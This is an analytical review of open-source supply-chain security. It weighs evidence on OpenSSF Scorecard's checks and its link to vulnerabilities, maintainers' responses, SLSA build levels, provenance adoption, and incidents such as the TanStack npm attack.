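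Several other checks recognise only certain tools or look only in certain places. Zahan reports that the static-analysis check gives points for only three tools, and 96.9% of the npm repositories scored 0, including any that used only other tools. The signed-releases check looks on GitHub, but npm developers mostly publish through npm, so it was inconclusive for 97.7% of the repositories. The binary-files check takes off a point for each file without examining it, so ten harmless test files bring the score to 0. The licence check is about law and has no direct connection with security.

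A project can also pass a check without gaining the benefit the check is meant to indicate. The check for dependency-update tools records whether a bot is switched on, not whether maintainers accept its updates, and they may not accept most of them, as with Greenkeeper. Scorecard's developers strongly recommend that maintainers use two-factor authentication, but Scorecard cannot check for it because GitHub and GitLab keep that information private.

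A check can measure the right thing and still give the wrong result. Zahan ran Scorecard locally on repositories whose public score was 10 out of 10 on the check for known vulnerabilities, and found known vulnerabilities in several of them.

### Higher scores, more reported vulnerabilities

Flaws in individual checks would matter less if the overall score still identified safer projects, but the first direct test did not find that it does. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared the overall scores of 2,422 npm and PyPI packages with the number of vulnerabilities publicly reported in each. The researchers expected packages with higher scores to have fewer reported vulnerabilities, but each additional point was associated with about 0.5 more. The association was weak, as the score explained only 4% of the variation in reported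 vulnerabilities between packages.

Popularity could produce this result even if good practices don't make software worse. A vulnerability is counted only if somebody finds and reports it, and people look hardest at popular packages. The packages in the sample averaged 72 million downloads in a year. Suppose two packages each contain 20 flaws, and researchers have found eight in the famous one and one in the obscure one. The famous package looks eight times worse, and it is also more likely to have a team that reviews code and earns a high score. Zahan and colleagues suggest popularity as a possible explanation but did not control for it. A security policy could also raise the count by itself, because it tells outsiders how to report a flaw.

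Another limitation is that Zahan and colleagues, who started from scores for about 960,000 packages, kept only those with at least one reported vulnerability. The result therefore compares packages with few reports to packages with many. It cannot show whether a high-scoring package is less likely to have any vulnerability at all, which is what a user would most like to know.

The paper also tested the checks individually, using four statistical models. The best model explained 12% of the variation in vulnerability counts, and one did worse than guessing the average. The most useful predictors were maintenance, code review, branch protection and having a security policy. The paper recommends these practices as ways to reduce vulnerabilities, but the evidence doesn't establish that they do. A check can be a useful predictor because projects that do well on it have more vulnerabilities, and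 in the same data, projects with higher overall scores did have more.

### Fewer open vulnerabilities in npm

Zahan and Williams returned to the question with about 60 times as many packages, all from npm, and different outcome measures. They counted open vulnerabilities, meaning known flaws in a project or its dependencies that are still unfixed in that project. A project that finds, publishes and repairs ten flaws has ten vulnerabilities on the 2022 measure but none on this one. They also measured how long a package kept using an outdated dependency after a new version came out, and how long it kept using a vulnerable one after a fix came out.

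Zahan and colleagues analysed the data twice, and the second analysis appears in Zahan's dissertation and in the revised version of the paper, retitled *Assumptions to Evidence*. Both analyses matched high-scoring repositories with low-scoring ones on characteristics such as size, age and popularity, and found that high scorers had fewer open vulnerabilities and updated their dependencies faster. Their results on the repair of vulnerable dependencies conflict completely.

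| | First analysis | Revised analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 146,951 | 145,817 |
| What counts as a high score | Above the median | Top quarter (3 or more) |
| Characteristics matched | 5 | 6, adding time since the last commit |
| Repair time for high scorers | 74.7 days longer | 216.8 days shorter |
| Repair time for high scorers among older projects | Longer | 429.8 days shorter |

In the revised analysis, high scorers also had 5.2 fewer open vulnerabilities and were 52.3 days faster on updates. A difference of 216.8 days is about a fifth of the average repair time in the first analysis, which was 1,085 days.

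The revised figures are better because the method improved, particularly by adding the time since the last commit, since an abandoned package scores badly and also never repairs anything. But the statistical margin of error for repair time, 193 to 242 days, understates the uncertainty, because a few reasonable changes in method moved the estimate by 291 days. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear which change reversed the result. Repair times also exist for only 15% of the packages, because the others had no vulnerable dependency with a fix available.

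### Reading the coefficients

Both analyses used regression models as well as matching, and the models' coefficients are easy to misread. The models have a log link, meaning they predict the logarithm of the expected number of vulnerabilities. A one-unit increase in a variable with coefficient *b* therefore multiplies the expected number by e^*b*, where e is about 2.718, instead of adding *b* to it.

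In the first analysis the coefficient for open vulnerabilities was −1.4, which means that each extra point of score multiplies the expected number by e^−1.4, or about 0.25, a drop of 75%. Three extra points would mean over 98% fewer open vulnerabilities, which is hard to believe. Zahan and Williams misread the coefficient as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point. In the revised analysis the same type of model did not produce stable results, and a simpler one gave −0.20, or 18% fewer vulnerabilities per point. Among the matched repositories the coefficient was −0.26, or 23% fewer. Repair time in the revised model was about 5% shorter per point before matching and 15% shorter after it.

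### The outcome inside the score

One of Scorecard's 18 checks is for known vulnerabilities. Its score starts at 10 and drops by a point for each vulnerability, so a project with ten or more gets 0. Zahan used this check to count open vulnerabilities. The dissertation's tests of individual practices leave the check out, because including it would mean using a project's vulnerabilities to predict its vulnerabilities. However, the overall score appears to be the one that Scorecard publishes, which includes the check.

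The overlap is large enough to matter. For the small npm package with a total weight of 67.5, going from ten vulnerabilities to none adds 1.11 points. That would raise a repository at the median of 2.0 to 3.1, which is in the top quarter, without its maintainer adopting any new practice. Some repositories therefore count as high scorers because they have few open vulnerabilities, so the finding that high scorers have few open vulnerabilities is partly circular. The size of this effect is unknown, but anyone with the data could measure it by recalculating the totals without the vulnerability check.

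The 2022 study does not have this problem, since none of its packages had open vulnerabilities that the check could detect. The problem affects the results for update and repair times less, because the score does not include those times directly. It still affects them somewhat, since a package with up-to-date dependencies usually has fewer known vulnerabilities and so gets a better score.

### What matching leaves out

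The dissertation matched repositories on contributors, time since the last commit, downloads, dependencies, age and size. Zahan notes that developers' motivation, company policy and money could still explain part of the gap.

After matching, repositories with a proper licence file had fewer open vulnerabilities, repaired vulnerable dependencies sooner and updated faster. A licence file cannot cause any of this, and Zahan agrees that the check has little to do with security. The most likely explanation is that people who remember the licence also look after their dependencies. The same carefulness could also produce the apparent benefit of a high overall score.

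By contrast, repositories that scored well on code review had more open vulnerabilities and were slower to repair and update, even after matching. Zahan suggests that reviewers find more flaws, which would explain the higher count but not the slower repairs. Reviewed projects may be more complex in ways that size and age do not capture.

Timing is also a problem, because the repair and update times are averages over a package's whole life, while the score is a snapshot whose "maintained" check covers only the last 90 days. Many of the repairs and updates therefore happened before the practices that supposedly affected them. Zahan recommends studies that record when a project adopts each practice and track the project from then on.

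Even as a prediction, the finding has limits for someone choosing a package. Among repositories with few downloads, high scorers took 146 days longer than low scorers to update their dependencies, and among those with little recent activity they took 212 days longer. Users have the least other information about these packages. A score of 3 counted as high, so the comparison is mostly between projects that do almost nothing Scorecard can detect and projects that do a little. It does not show whether a package that scores 8 is safer than one that scores 6.

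## Whether maintainers act on their Scorecard score

A project can have a Scorecard score for years before anyone who works on it finds out. The score can change how maintainers work only if they hear about it, decide it deserves their time and act on it. Most of the figures on how many do so come from Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to follow security practices and charged the businesses that relied on their packages. Tidelift therefore had a commercial interest in finding that such payments work.

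### From hearing about the score to acting on it

Tidelift surveyed more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024. Grams reports in *Maintainers are much more likely to align with the OpenSSF Scorecard* that 40% of them knew of Scorecard, up from 28% in the previous survey. Of those who knew of it, 30% had begun to bring their projects into line with its requirements, 18% planned to begin within a year, and 40% had no plans to. About 12% of all the maintainers surveyed had therefore started work.

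Even 12 in 100 is probably too high for maintainers in general. Among respondents who knew of Scorecard, 49% of Tidelift's paid partners had begun acting on it, against 16% of everyone else. For the overall figure to be 30%, partners must have made up about 42% of this group, but Hanford (2023), in *New data showing the impact of paying maintainers*, puts the number of maintainers under contract in the hundreds. The 16% is therefore a better guide to a typical maintainer, and it implies that about six in 100 have heard of Scorecard and acted on it.

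The gap between 49% and 16% is too wide to be chance, and Grams calls it some of the clearest evidence Tidelift has seen that paying maintainers gets results. But Tidelift pays its partners for many of the practices that Scorecard checks, so they were partly reporting that they had kept to their contracts. People who sign such a contract are also likely to care more about security already. It is more surprising that about half of the partners who knew of Scorecard had not begun to act on their scores.

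In a separate survey by the Linux Foundation, OpenSSF's parent organisation, 69% of open-source contributors wanted defined best practices for secure development, and 49% wanted incentives from employers (Hendrick and Ramaswami, 2023, *Maintainer Perspectives on Open Source Software Security*).

### A year of public scores

If public scores pushed maintainers to improve, the average score should rise over time. Sonatype, a software-security company, compared Scorecard results from June 2022 and July 2023 and found no steady improvement. Its *Open Source Security Practices* reports that the number of projects with any code review fell by more than 15%, and by 8.6% among projects that were still active. Changes to the checks could distort this comparison, but Sonatype judged that the code-review check had become easier to pass. Sonatype also counted inconclusive results as zero, so some projects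 that appeared to stop reviewing code may only have had no changes to review.

The flat average is weak evidence that maintainers ignore their scores, because only 118,028 of the 1,176,407 projects, about 10%, had any recent activity. Of those active in 2022, 24,104 were inactive a year later. If one in 20 active projects had raised its score by a full point, the overall average would have risen by only 0.005.

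### What Tidelift's payments bought

In the most direct test of payment, Tidelift paid a group of maintainers between June 2022 and May 2023 specifically to improve their Scorecard results. Hanford reports that their average score reached 7.2 out of 10, compared with 3.3 for packages without such investment, and that Tidelift raised scores by 57%.

A 57% rise to 7.2 implies a starting point of about 4.6, already well above the other packages. Some of the rise also seems to have come before the payments for Scorecard work. Meyers, Brackett and Scott (2024) note in *O$$ Security*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that Tidelift tracked the group for 20 months, which takes the record back to September 2021. Hanford says that by June 2022 the group was already scoring higher than it had in September 2021.

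The group had only 26 members, and Tidelift did not choose them at random or say clearly which packages it compared them with. Still, their scores rose by more than two points while the others stayed flat or fell, probably because Tidelift was paying for that improvement. Tidelift's figures don't show whether the packages became safer, because they measure points, not vulnerabilities or attacks. Under the current weights, a project would gain about 2.9 points by adding a dependency-update bot, read-only workflow tokens, a security policy, pinned build scripts and a static-analysis tool if it had none of them before. One person could set up all five in a few days. Some of these changes reduce real risks (an attacker who steals a read-only token can't use it to change the code), but none of them requires anyone to look at the code more carefully.

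Some of the work Tidelift paid for does not affect the Scorecard score. Tidelift's showcase project, urllib3, a Python package with over 450 million downloads a month, reached a score of 9.6. Tidelift's *Paying maintainers to improve their project’s security practices* mentions that urllib3's maintainers also adopted two-factor authentication, which Scorecard cannot detect.

The improvement may not last once the payments stop. Meyers and colleagues report that 55% of the group were either unlikely to continue the Scorecard work without pay or neutral about doing so. Practices that need ongoing work, such as code review, are the most likely to lapse.

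### Funding across popular packages

Meyers and colleagues looked beyond Tidelift's own sample. They ran Scorecard on the 1,000 most popular packages in each of the PyPI and npm registries and used a program to detect whether each package had any of several common types of funding.

| Funding detected | Average score, Python | Average score, npm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 4.30 |
| Any | 5.58 | 4.26 |
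| Tidelift | 6.55 | 4.34 |
| Open Collective (group fundraising) | 6.36 | 5.42 |
| GitHub Sponsors, to the organisation | 6.01 | 5.68 |
| GitHub Sponsors, to an individual | 5.52 | 4.31 |

In Python, every type of funding is associated with a higher score. In npm, Tidelift's packages score about the same as packages with no funding, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.2 that Tidelift reports for its special group. Tidelift requires a security policy, and its npm packages scored 6.5 points higher than unfunded ones on that check, which any file named SECURITY.md satisfied. But they scored 3.7 points lower on the check for dependency-update tools. Under the published weights, the first difference adds about 0.31 to the total score and the second subtracts about 0.27. Maintainers seem to have done what the contract required without becoming more careful overall.

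Meyers and colleagues' first answer to whether more money means better security is "kind of". Their study covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether money improves practices or well-run projects attract money, and they consider both plausible.

### Paying for security work directly

A pilot programme that Google described in 2021 also offered rewards for several kinds of security work, including changes "that lead to higher OpenSSF Scorecard results", according to SecurityWeek.

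GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which began in November 2024, gives each project $10,000 and its maintainers a three-week security course with expert help. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era*, the fund pays $6,000 during the course and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after six and 12 months. Holding back 40% of the money gives maintainers a reason to keep working on security after the course, at least for a year.

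GitHub reports results as problems found and fixed. Its *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025) says the first 71 projects fixed over 1,100 flaws detected by CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, or about 15 each. *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026), also from GitHub, covers 138 projects. It reports that maintainers dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys, and it counts 191 new entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The new entries are probably good news, because they mean maintainers are finding flaws and telling users about them.

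These outcomes measure security more directly than a Scorecard total does. But GitHub has no comparison group, and maintainers who apply for a security course might have fixed many of the same flaws anyway. Another headline figure, that 99% of the 67 projects in the third session finished with core GitHub security features switched on, reflects completing a checklist as much as it reflects security.

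### Why maintainers ignore the score

In October 2022 Pedro Nacht, a Google engineer, asked the developers of the programming language PHP to install the Scorecard action, a workflow that reruns the checks and lists shortfalls on the project's GitHub security page. Nacht was on a team that, according to Google (2023), helps the maintainers of critical open-source projects with security full time. His request started a discussion on PHP's mailing list (Nacht, 2022) that is a good record of why maintainers turn the tool down.

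One contributor, Jordan, objected that nobody was paying PHP's volunteers to meet such targets, and that Google would do better to help than to supply a tool that "makes volunteers feel obligated in ways that employees do". Another, Dan, asked Nacht to consider whether it was moral for OpenSSF to make such requests of volunteers at all. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports similar resentment in Tidelift's survey, where half of the respondents said they disliked being paid too little or nothing, and 60% had quit or considered quitting.

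Tim Düsterhus, another PHP developer, objected that the warnings were wrong. Scorecard had flagged one workflow for not declaring read-only permissions at the top of its file. But the workflow declared them further down, and the repository made all workflows read-only by default, a setting Scorecard did not seem to detect. Düsterhus called this a double false positive. He also argued that once maintainers have made the easy fixes, the only warnings left are about changes they have reasons to refuse, and those warnings stay on the page permanently.

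This argument is persuasive for PHP, whose core developers already knew the value of code review and had decided how much of it they could manage. It is weaker for a small package whose maintainer has never thought about workflow permissions, though that maintainer is unlikely to have heard of Scorecard.

Errors in a few checks can discredit the others. Joyce Brum, also of Google, collected maintainers' objections in *(Feedback) Unclear value proposition for Action* (2022). In one case, Scorecard did not recognise Clippy, a common tool for checking Rust code, or the dependency files of Cargo, Rust's package manager. The maintainers concluded that they could not trust its recommendations. Grams suggests that the check for binary files may put off JavaScript maintainers, since npm packages rarely contain any, but this is a poor example because nearly all npm projects score well on that check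 without trying.

Nacht withdrew the proposal, but Düsterhus welcomed a pull request to tidy up the flagged workflow and said outsiders who fixed obvious problems would generally be well received. PHP's developers were willing to accept free security work even though they had no interest in the score.

### The score as a to-do list

In April 2024, maintainers of Express, a popular JavaScript framework for building websites, had a similar argument in *OpenSSF Scorecard Report updated!* (2024), but kept using Scorecard. An automated report had listed 14 repositories with scores between 3.4 and 6.2. One maintainer thought the scores seemed very low and wrote that "most of it doesn't feel relevant or actionable". Ulises Gascón, who had introduced Scorecard to the project, answered that everything except fuzzing was actionable, and linked to examples.

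Gascón was copying the security group of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside web browsers. That group had started with very low scores and worked through the list, and its members still review score changes at their meetings. They also use the fixes to recruit newcomers, because the fixes are small and easy to check. In *EFI*, the thread that proposed the plan for Express, a contributor suggested starting with the easy fixes and monitoring the results regularly "rather than targeting" a score.

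Hegewald and Beyer used Scorecard in much the same way to advise scientists who write software. They combined its risk ratings with their own estimate of how hard each practice is to adopt, and recommended the three practices with the best balance of security and effort. A list like this can be useful even if the total score is a poor guide to security, because maintainers can skip any item that doesn't fit their project.

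The Express report gives a rough idea of how much such work changes the score. Twelve of the 14 scores had risen since the previous check and two had fallen, with a median change of 0.2. The table listed only repositories whose scores had changed, so it overstates the typical change. Part of the rise may also come from the "maintained" check, which counts each fix as recent activity.

### The missing before-and-after study

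During the PHP discussion, a participant named Tyson asked Nacht for research comparing projects that had been offered the tool with projects that had not. Nacht could cite only a Sonatype analysis showing that scores predict security, and acknowledged that this was not quite what Tyson had asked for. No published study seems to have made the comparison since.

This study would be fairly easy to do, because installing the action leaves a dated file in the repository and OpenSSF publishes its scores. A simple before-and-after comparison would have the same weakness as the npm badge study, since a maintainer who installs the action may already be doing a general clean-up. Google's team could have avoided this by listing suitable projects and choosing at random which to approach first. This encouragement design would have added almost no work beyond the visits the team was already making.

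### Chasing points

The maintainers of Bootstrap, a widely used toolkit for designing web pages, show how a public score can become a goal. In *Enable OpenSSF Scorecard Github Action and Badge*, one of them disagreed with the check for pinned dependencies but wrote that Bootstrap's score of 7.2 was "not good enough". Brum calculated that full marks for pinning would raise the score only to 7.6, while full marks on four other checks would raise it to 9.6. Pride in the score is useful if those four practices make Bootstrap safer, but the score would rise just as much if they didn't.

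StepSecurity's website generates pull requests that fix common Scorecard complaints with one click, and Sharma (2024), in *Secure Software Development*, presents them as a way to raise a project's score. By StepSecurity's own count, 130 maintainers had used the feature to create 400 pull requests across 310 repositories, very few compared with the roughly one million projects that Scorecard rates. Fixes generated this way can still improve a project's security.

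Scorecard's warnings linked to StepSecurity's site. In the discussion that Brum opened, evverx, a contributor to systemd, a core component of most Linux systems, complained that the resulting semi-automated pull requests fixed "imaginary" security issues and that the links led well-meaning people to add a StepSecurity tool of doubtful value. Someone from StepSecurity replied that evverx had not reviewed the tool properly. Brum agreed with evverx on one point, that leaving an action unpinned is not really a security issue if it has only read access. Express's maintainers chose to write their own pull requests instead of using the generated ones.

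Template policy files are the other likely form of box-ticking. Nacht suggested that PHP could add a security policy file pointing to the reporting instructions already on its wiki. This would help researchers who looked for such a file, but PHP would handle vulnerability reports as before. Düsterhus was happy to change the workflow file partly because it might make "some automated scanner happy" and stop users asking about the results.

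All of this evidence is anecdotal. Nobody seems to have counted how many projects raised their scores without improving their security, or checked whether projects with a new policy file answer vulnerability reports any faster. The closest statistic is that Tidelift's npm packages scored 6.5 points higher than unfunded packages on the policy check, while their overall scores matched. But Tidelift's maintainers may have written a policy because they were paid to, and then followed it.

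## SLSA levels and build provenance

Scorecard's policy check gives points for a file that anyone can write in a minute. SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), a set of progressively stricter levels for build processes, requires evidence that is harder to fake. This evidence is called provenance, and it is a signed record, produced automatically by the build system, of where, how and from what source code a package was built. A cross-industry group introduced SLSA in 2021, and it is now part of OpenSSF.

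### What the build levels certify

Package users usually don't install the exact code that people read on GitHub. During the build, a program packs the source code, and often compresses or translates it, into the file that goes to the registry. An attacker who interferes with the build can put malicious code into the package while the public source code stays clean. SLSA's build levels rate how hard it would be to do this without the provenance revealing it.

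| Build level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The build system records how it built the package | Honest mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also keeps builds apart from one another and from its signing key | Tampering during the build |

Level 1 helps catch accidents, such as a release built from code that isn't in the official repository. The provenance record may be incomplete and unsigned, and SLSA's specification calls this level "trivial to bypass or forge".

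At Level 2, the build runs on a hosted service, such as GitHub Actions, instead of on somebody's laptop. The service signs the provenance record, so a package altered after the build no longer matches it. Faking the record now takes a deliberate attack, though according to SLSA the attack may be easy.

Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another, even within the same project, and to keep the steps that a project's developers write from accessing the key that signs the record. Getting past these protections should require a flaw that most attackers could not exploit.

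Maintainers do nearly the same work at every level. They choose a build service, build in a consistent way and publish the provenance record. A build level is therefore more a rating of the service than of the maintainer's care. SLSA lets services assess themselves if they publish their answers. The levels don't cover code quality, malicious developers or dependencies, so a package at Level 3 can rely entirely on packages at Level 0.

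### What a verifier has to check

A provenance record identifies the package by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. It also names the build service, the type of build, and the outside instructions the service received, most importantly which repository to build. It may list the dependencies that the build fetched, but no SLSA level requires that list to be complete.

The record does not have to include a level. Each verifier keeps a list of the build services it trusts and the highest level at which it trusts each one. A cautious verifier may treat a service advertised as Level 3 as only Level 2, and any service not on the list counts as Level 1.

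A package with a valid signature can still be malicious. Suppose the maintainers of a package called tinydate build it on GitHub Actions from their own repository. An attacker steals their npm password, copies the repository, adds malicious code to the copy, and builds that on GitHub Actions too. The resulting package has genuine provenance, so a verifier who checks only the signature, the digest and the build service will find nothing wrong. The only sign of the attack is that the provenance record names the attacker's repository.

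SLSA's procedure therefore has a second step, in which the verifier compares the build service, repository and instructions with the values expected for that package. According to the specification, "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". An optional third step repeats the process for the dependencies.

Checking a package's provenance also requires knowing what provenance to expect. The maintainers can declare it, or it can follow from the package's name, as in the programming language Go, where the name is the repository's address. Under a third option, "trust on first use", a tool accepts the first version it sees and warns if the provenance later changes.

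In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) replayed trust on first use on real release histories and found that it can produce many false alarms. The signer's identity includes the branch or tag (a label on one version of the code) from which the build ran, so in many projects it changes with every release. Of 165 packages with at least two signed releases, 125 would have set off an alarm. Ignoring the branch or tag cut that to 23.

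### The Source Track and the old Level 4

Version 1.2 of the specification adds a second set of levels, the Source Track, which covers how changes get into the source code before anyone builds it. Source Level 1 requires a version-control system. Level 2 requires a history that nobody can rewrite and a signed record for each change. At Level 3, the project must continuously enforce its own technical rules, such as mandatory tests, and after a lapse the period of continuous enforcement starts over. Level 4 requires two trusted people to review every change, which rules out anyone who maintains a package alone, as Scorecard's code-review check does.

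The first draft of SLSA had one ladder with four levels that mixed source and build requirements. Its Level 4 asked for several difficult things at once:

- two-person review
- pinned dependencies
- a complete list of dependencies in the provenance
- "hermetic" builds, which use nothing beyond their declared inputs
- reproducible builds, which give an identical file when someone else repeats them

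SLSA version 1.0, released in April 2023, kept only the build requirements and stopped at Level 3. The stated reason for dropping the source requirements was to focus on the build track, and SLSA lists most of the other dropped requirements as candidates for a future Build Level 4.

Difficulty was probably another reason. According to SLSA, hermetic builds would require substantial changes to both build services and each project's build. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 survey in which over half of the respondents found some SLSA practices, such as hermetic builds, hard to implement.

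Repeating somebody else's build is hard as well. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from public information alone. After they allowed for harmless differences such as timestamps, their rebuilds matched 25% to 80% of the packages, depending on the registry. Many failed because the researchers could not identify the exact source code the maintainers had used.

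Dropping Level 4 made the standard more achievable, but it also made Build Level 3 the highest level in its track, so readers can easily mistake it for a perfect score.

### What keeps projects from adopting SLSA

Tamanna and colleagues collected 1,523 GitHub issues (public bug reports, questions and requests) that mentioned SLSA between June 2021 and September 2023. They used a program to group the issues by shared words, and read 179 closely to identify the kinds of problems people had.

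| Problem | Issues | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Complex implementation | 901 | The tools fail or do not suit the project's setup |
| Unclear communication | 357 | The documentation is confusing or leaves terms undefined |
| Limited feasibility | 219 | Checking attestations is awkward, or there is no second reviewer |
| Unclear relevance | 46 | It is not clear which attacks SLSA prevents |

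One user could not work out how to point the official tool to the finished file and called it "a mystery". Others did not know what SLSA meant by "hosted", or how an attestation differs from provenance. An attestation is any signed statement about a piece of software that others can check, and provenance is one kind. The counts are rough because a program sorted the 1,523 issues and people did not read them all.

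Only 3% of the issues contain doubts about SLSA's relevance, probably because of how the repositories were chosen. All 233 repositories either belonged to the SLSA project or already used its tools, so the sample would include few maintainers who had considered and rejected SLSA or had never heard of it. The study is therefore weak evidence of why most projects don't adopt SLSA, though it is good evidence of what slows adopters down.

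Some participants wanted SLSA to work more like a game, in which developers aim for the next level. That could motivate people, but it could also encourage box-ticking, since a project can move up a level by switching build services without changing its other practices.

### How many packages carry provenance

Much of the complexity goes away when the publishing system creates the record itself, which is one benefit of trusted publishing. A maintainer tells the registry that a particular workflow in a particular repository may publish the package. When the workflow runs, the build service gives it a short-lived proof of identity, which the registry checks. The project no longer has to store a long-lived publishing token, a kind of password for programs, that somebody could steal.

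PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. npm automatically generates provenance for packages published this way (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025). Maintainers who publish in other ways have to opt in. GitHub, which owns npm, had meant to let adoption grow "organically", but in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* it urges projects to switch as soon as possible because attackers were not waiting.

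On PyPI, the standard tool for publishing from GitHub creates attestations by default. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of the year's uploads carried an attestation and that just over 20% of uploaded files came through trusted publishers. These figures are close, so most maintainers who use trusted publishing probably get attestations without deciding to. However, both figures count uploads rather than packages, so a project that releases often is counted many times.

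| What the figure covers | Share with provenance or a similar record |
|---|---|
| Uploads to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| Latest release of each package on npm, PyPI, Crates.io and RubyGems, 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Popular npm packages that release regularly, to September 2026 | 51.4% |
| Randomly chosen npm packages that release regularly, to September 2026 | 25.9% |

The second row comes from Solarin and colleagues. The last two come from Santos-Grueiro and are the best recent count for npm, but they cover only a little over 100 packages per group, all with at least four releases in about two and a half years. In one Santos-Grueiro sample, drawn from five registries, only 13.7% of the random candidates checked had released that often. If a quarter of those have provenance and the other candidates have none, the overall share is about 3.5%, which fits the second row.

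The most heavily used packages may have provenance less often than the popular group suggests. A small private audit from April 2026, *I audited the top 50 npm packages*, found provenance on the latest version of only six of the 50 most-downloaded packages. The audit needs checking. Many of these packages may be small, finished libraries whose last release came before provenance was common.

A package can also lack provenance because its maintainers are careful. *Publishing More Securely on npm*, written in late 2025 by the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many widely used JavaScript projects, advised maintainers of critical JavaScript packages to hold off on trusted publishing. It said that npm's version could not yet enforce two-factor authentication and that an attacker who took over an account could turn it off. It recommended publishing from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor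 login, which leaves no provenance on npm. Treating missing provenance as a sign of carelessness would have penalized projects that followed this advice.

### Better packages or better adopters

In Solarin and colleagues' experiment, outsiders could rebuild and match packages with provenance much more often than other packages. To separate the effect of the provenance record from the kind of project that has one, the researchers first rebuilt the same packages with and without using the provenance. Then they compared packages that had provenance with packages that did not, without using it for either group.

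| Registry | Gain from using the record (percentage points) | Gap between adopters and others, ignoring the record (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 0.8 | 18.2 |
| npm | 1.5 | 24.5 |
| PyPI | 3.6 | 39.9 |
| RubyGems | −0.9 | 16.5 |

Projects that publish provenance are easier to verify, but nearly all of this advantage is a selection effect. They also tend to build their packages in tidy, repeatable ways, which would make them easier to verify even without provenance. Provenance is still a useful signal for package users, but it may become less useful as default settings add it to projects that never thought about their build process. Nobody seems to have followed projects from before they adopted provenance to see whether their practices changed.

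### What happens when provenance is missing

The npm installer adds a package to a project whether or not it has provenance. Since November 2025, an alternative installer called pnpm has offered an optional check that refuses any version of a package with weaker evidence than an earlier version. The check ranks a trusted publisher above provenance, and provenance above no evidence. A package that has never had any evidence always passes.

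Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with the check switched on, compared with 17 million developers registered on npm. The count excludes private repositories, but it still suggests that few package users act on provenance.

Users who do turn the check on get false alarms. With one widely used version of pnpm, the check blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages. A single release caused 14 of these cases: version 6.3.1 of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week. In 2023 its maintainers fixed a security flaw in the newest version, which had provenance, and one of them then published the same fix for an older version by hand. pnpm now blocks that second release as a "possible package takeover".

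Developers have responded by making exceptions to the check. In 994 repositories they exempt semver 6.3.1, which is reasonable. But 290 repositories exempt whole packages, so the check no longer protects them against a bad release of those packages.

The check can also flag real attacks. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases, and found that the same rule would have flagged 17 releases in five of the attacks. In March 2026, for example, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a popular package for fetching data from the web, and published two malicious versions. Unlike earlier versions, these had not come through a trusted publisher, so pnpm's rule flags both. The rule also flags all eight malicious versions of the developer tool nx from 2025. These are reconstructions, not installs that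 pnpm is known to have stopped, and in two of the five attacks the absence of evidence is inferred.

In the 2024 attack on the Python package ultralytics, a check for missing attestations would not have caught the first two malicious versions, because they came through the project's own workflow. The attacker published two more with an old token that the project had not revoked. Those lacked the attestations that users could have expected, so the check could have flagged them.

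The axios attack also shows that missing provenance is hard to interpret. The maintainers had recently published version 0.30.3 by hand, without provenance, and the attacker's 0.30.4 also lacked provenance and listed the same account. A user who had exempted axios after the false alarm over 0.30.3 would have let the attack through.

In the other seven attacks, no earlier release had any evidence, so the rule had nothing to compare. In a wider census of npm malware, only 289 of 1,654 packages (17.5%) had earlier evidence, and a few large campaigns account for about half of those. The check should catch more attacks as provenance spreads, but attackers can adapt by adding evidence of their own. With the access they had, they could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past pnpm this way, because it checks whether provenance exists but not which repository it names.

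For now, waiting to install new releases protects users better. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of about three hours, so an installer that refused anything less than a day old would have avoided 36 of them. The rule for missing evidence would have blocked the other five. Waiting works only if somebody else finds the malicious code in the meantime.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages

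On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools for building web applications. Each package got two malicious versions within six minutes, according to GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). The code stole passwords and keys from computers that installed it and used those credentials to spread to other packages.

The attacker ran their own code inside TanStack's automated release process and used that process's trusted publishing identity to publish malicious packages, without needing the project's npm password. The provenance on those packages was valid and accurate. It named the right repository, workflow and branch, so a verifier who followed SLSA's steps, including the comparison with expected values, would have accepted it.

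Outside researchers noticed the malicious versions within about 20 minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports TanStack's admission that the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malicious code had not accidentally broken some tests. The discovery still came too late for some companies, including the monitoring-software company Grafana Labs. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* says that the attack reached the company the same day, although outside investigators found no evidence of tampering in the code it delivers to users.

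Several reports described this as a failure of SLSA's highest build level. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), published by HeroDevs, which sells support for old software, said the packages had "valid SLSA Build Level 3" attestations and that the signing had "worked exactly as designed, and that's the problem".

The SLSA project replied that the attestations were valid but the level was wrong. It explained that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build Level 2 because the build service does not have to isolate builds from one another. The attacker had planted files in a cache of reusable files that TanStack's workflows shared, and the release process later loaded them. Level 3 forbids this, as well as letting a build access the identity that signs its provenance.

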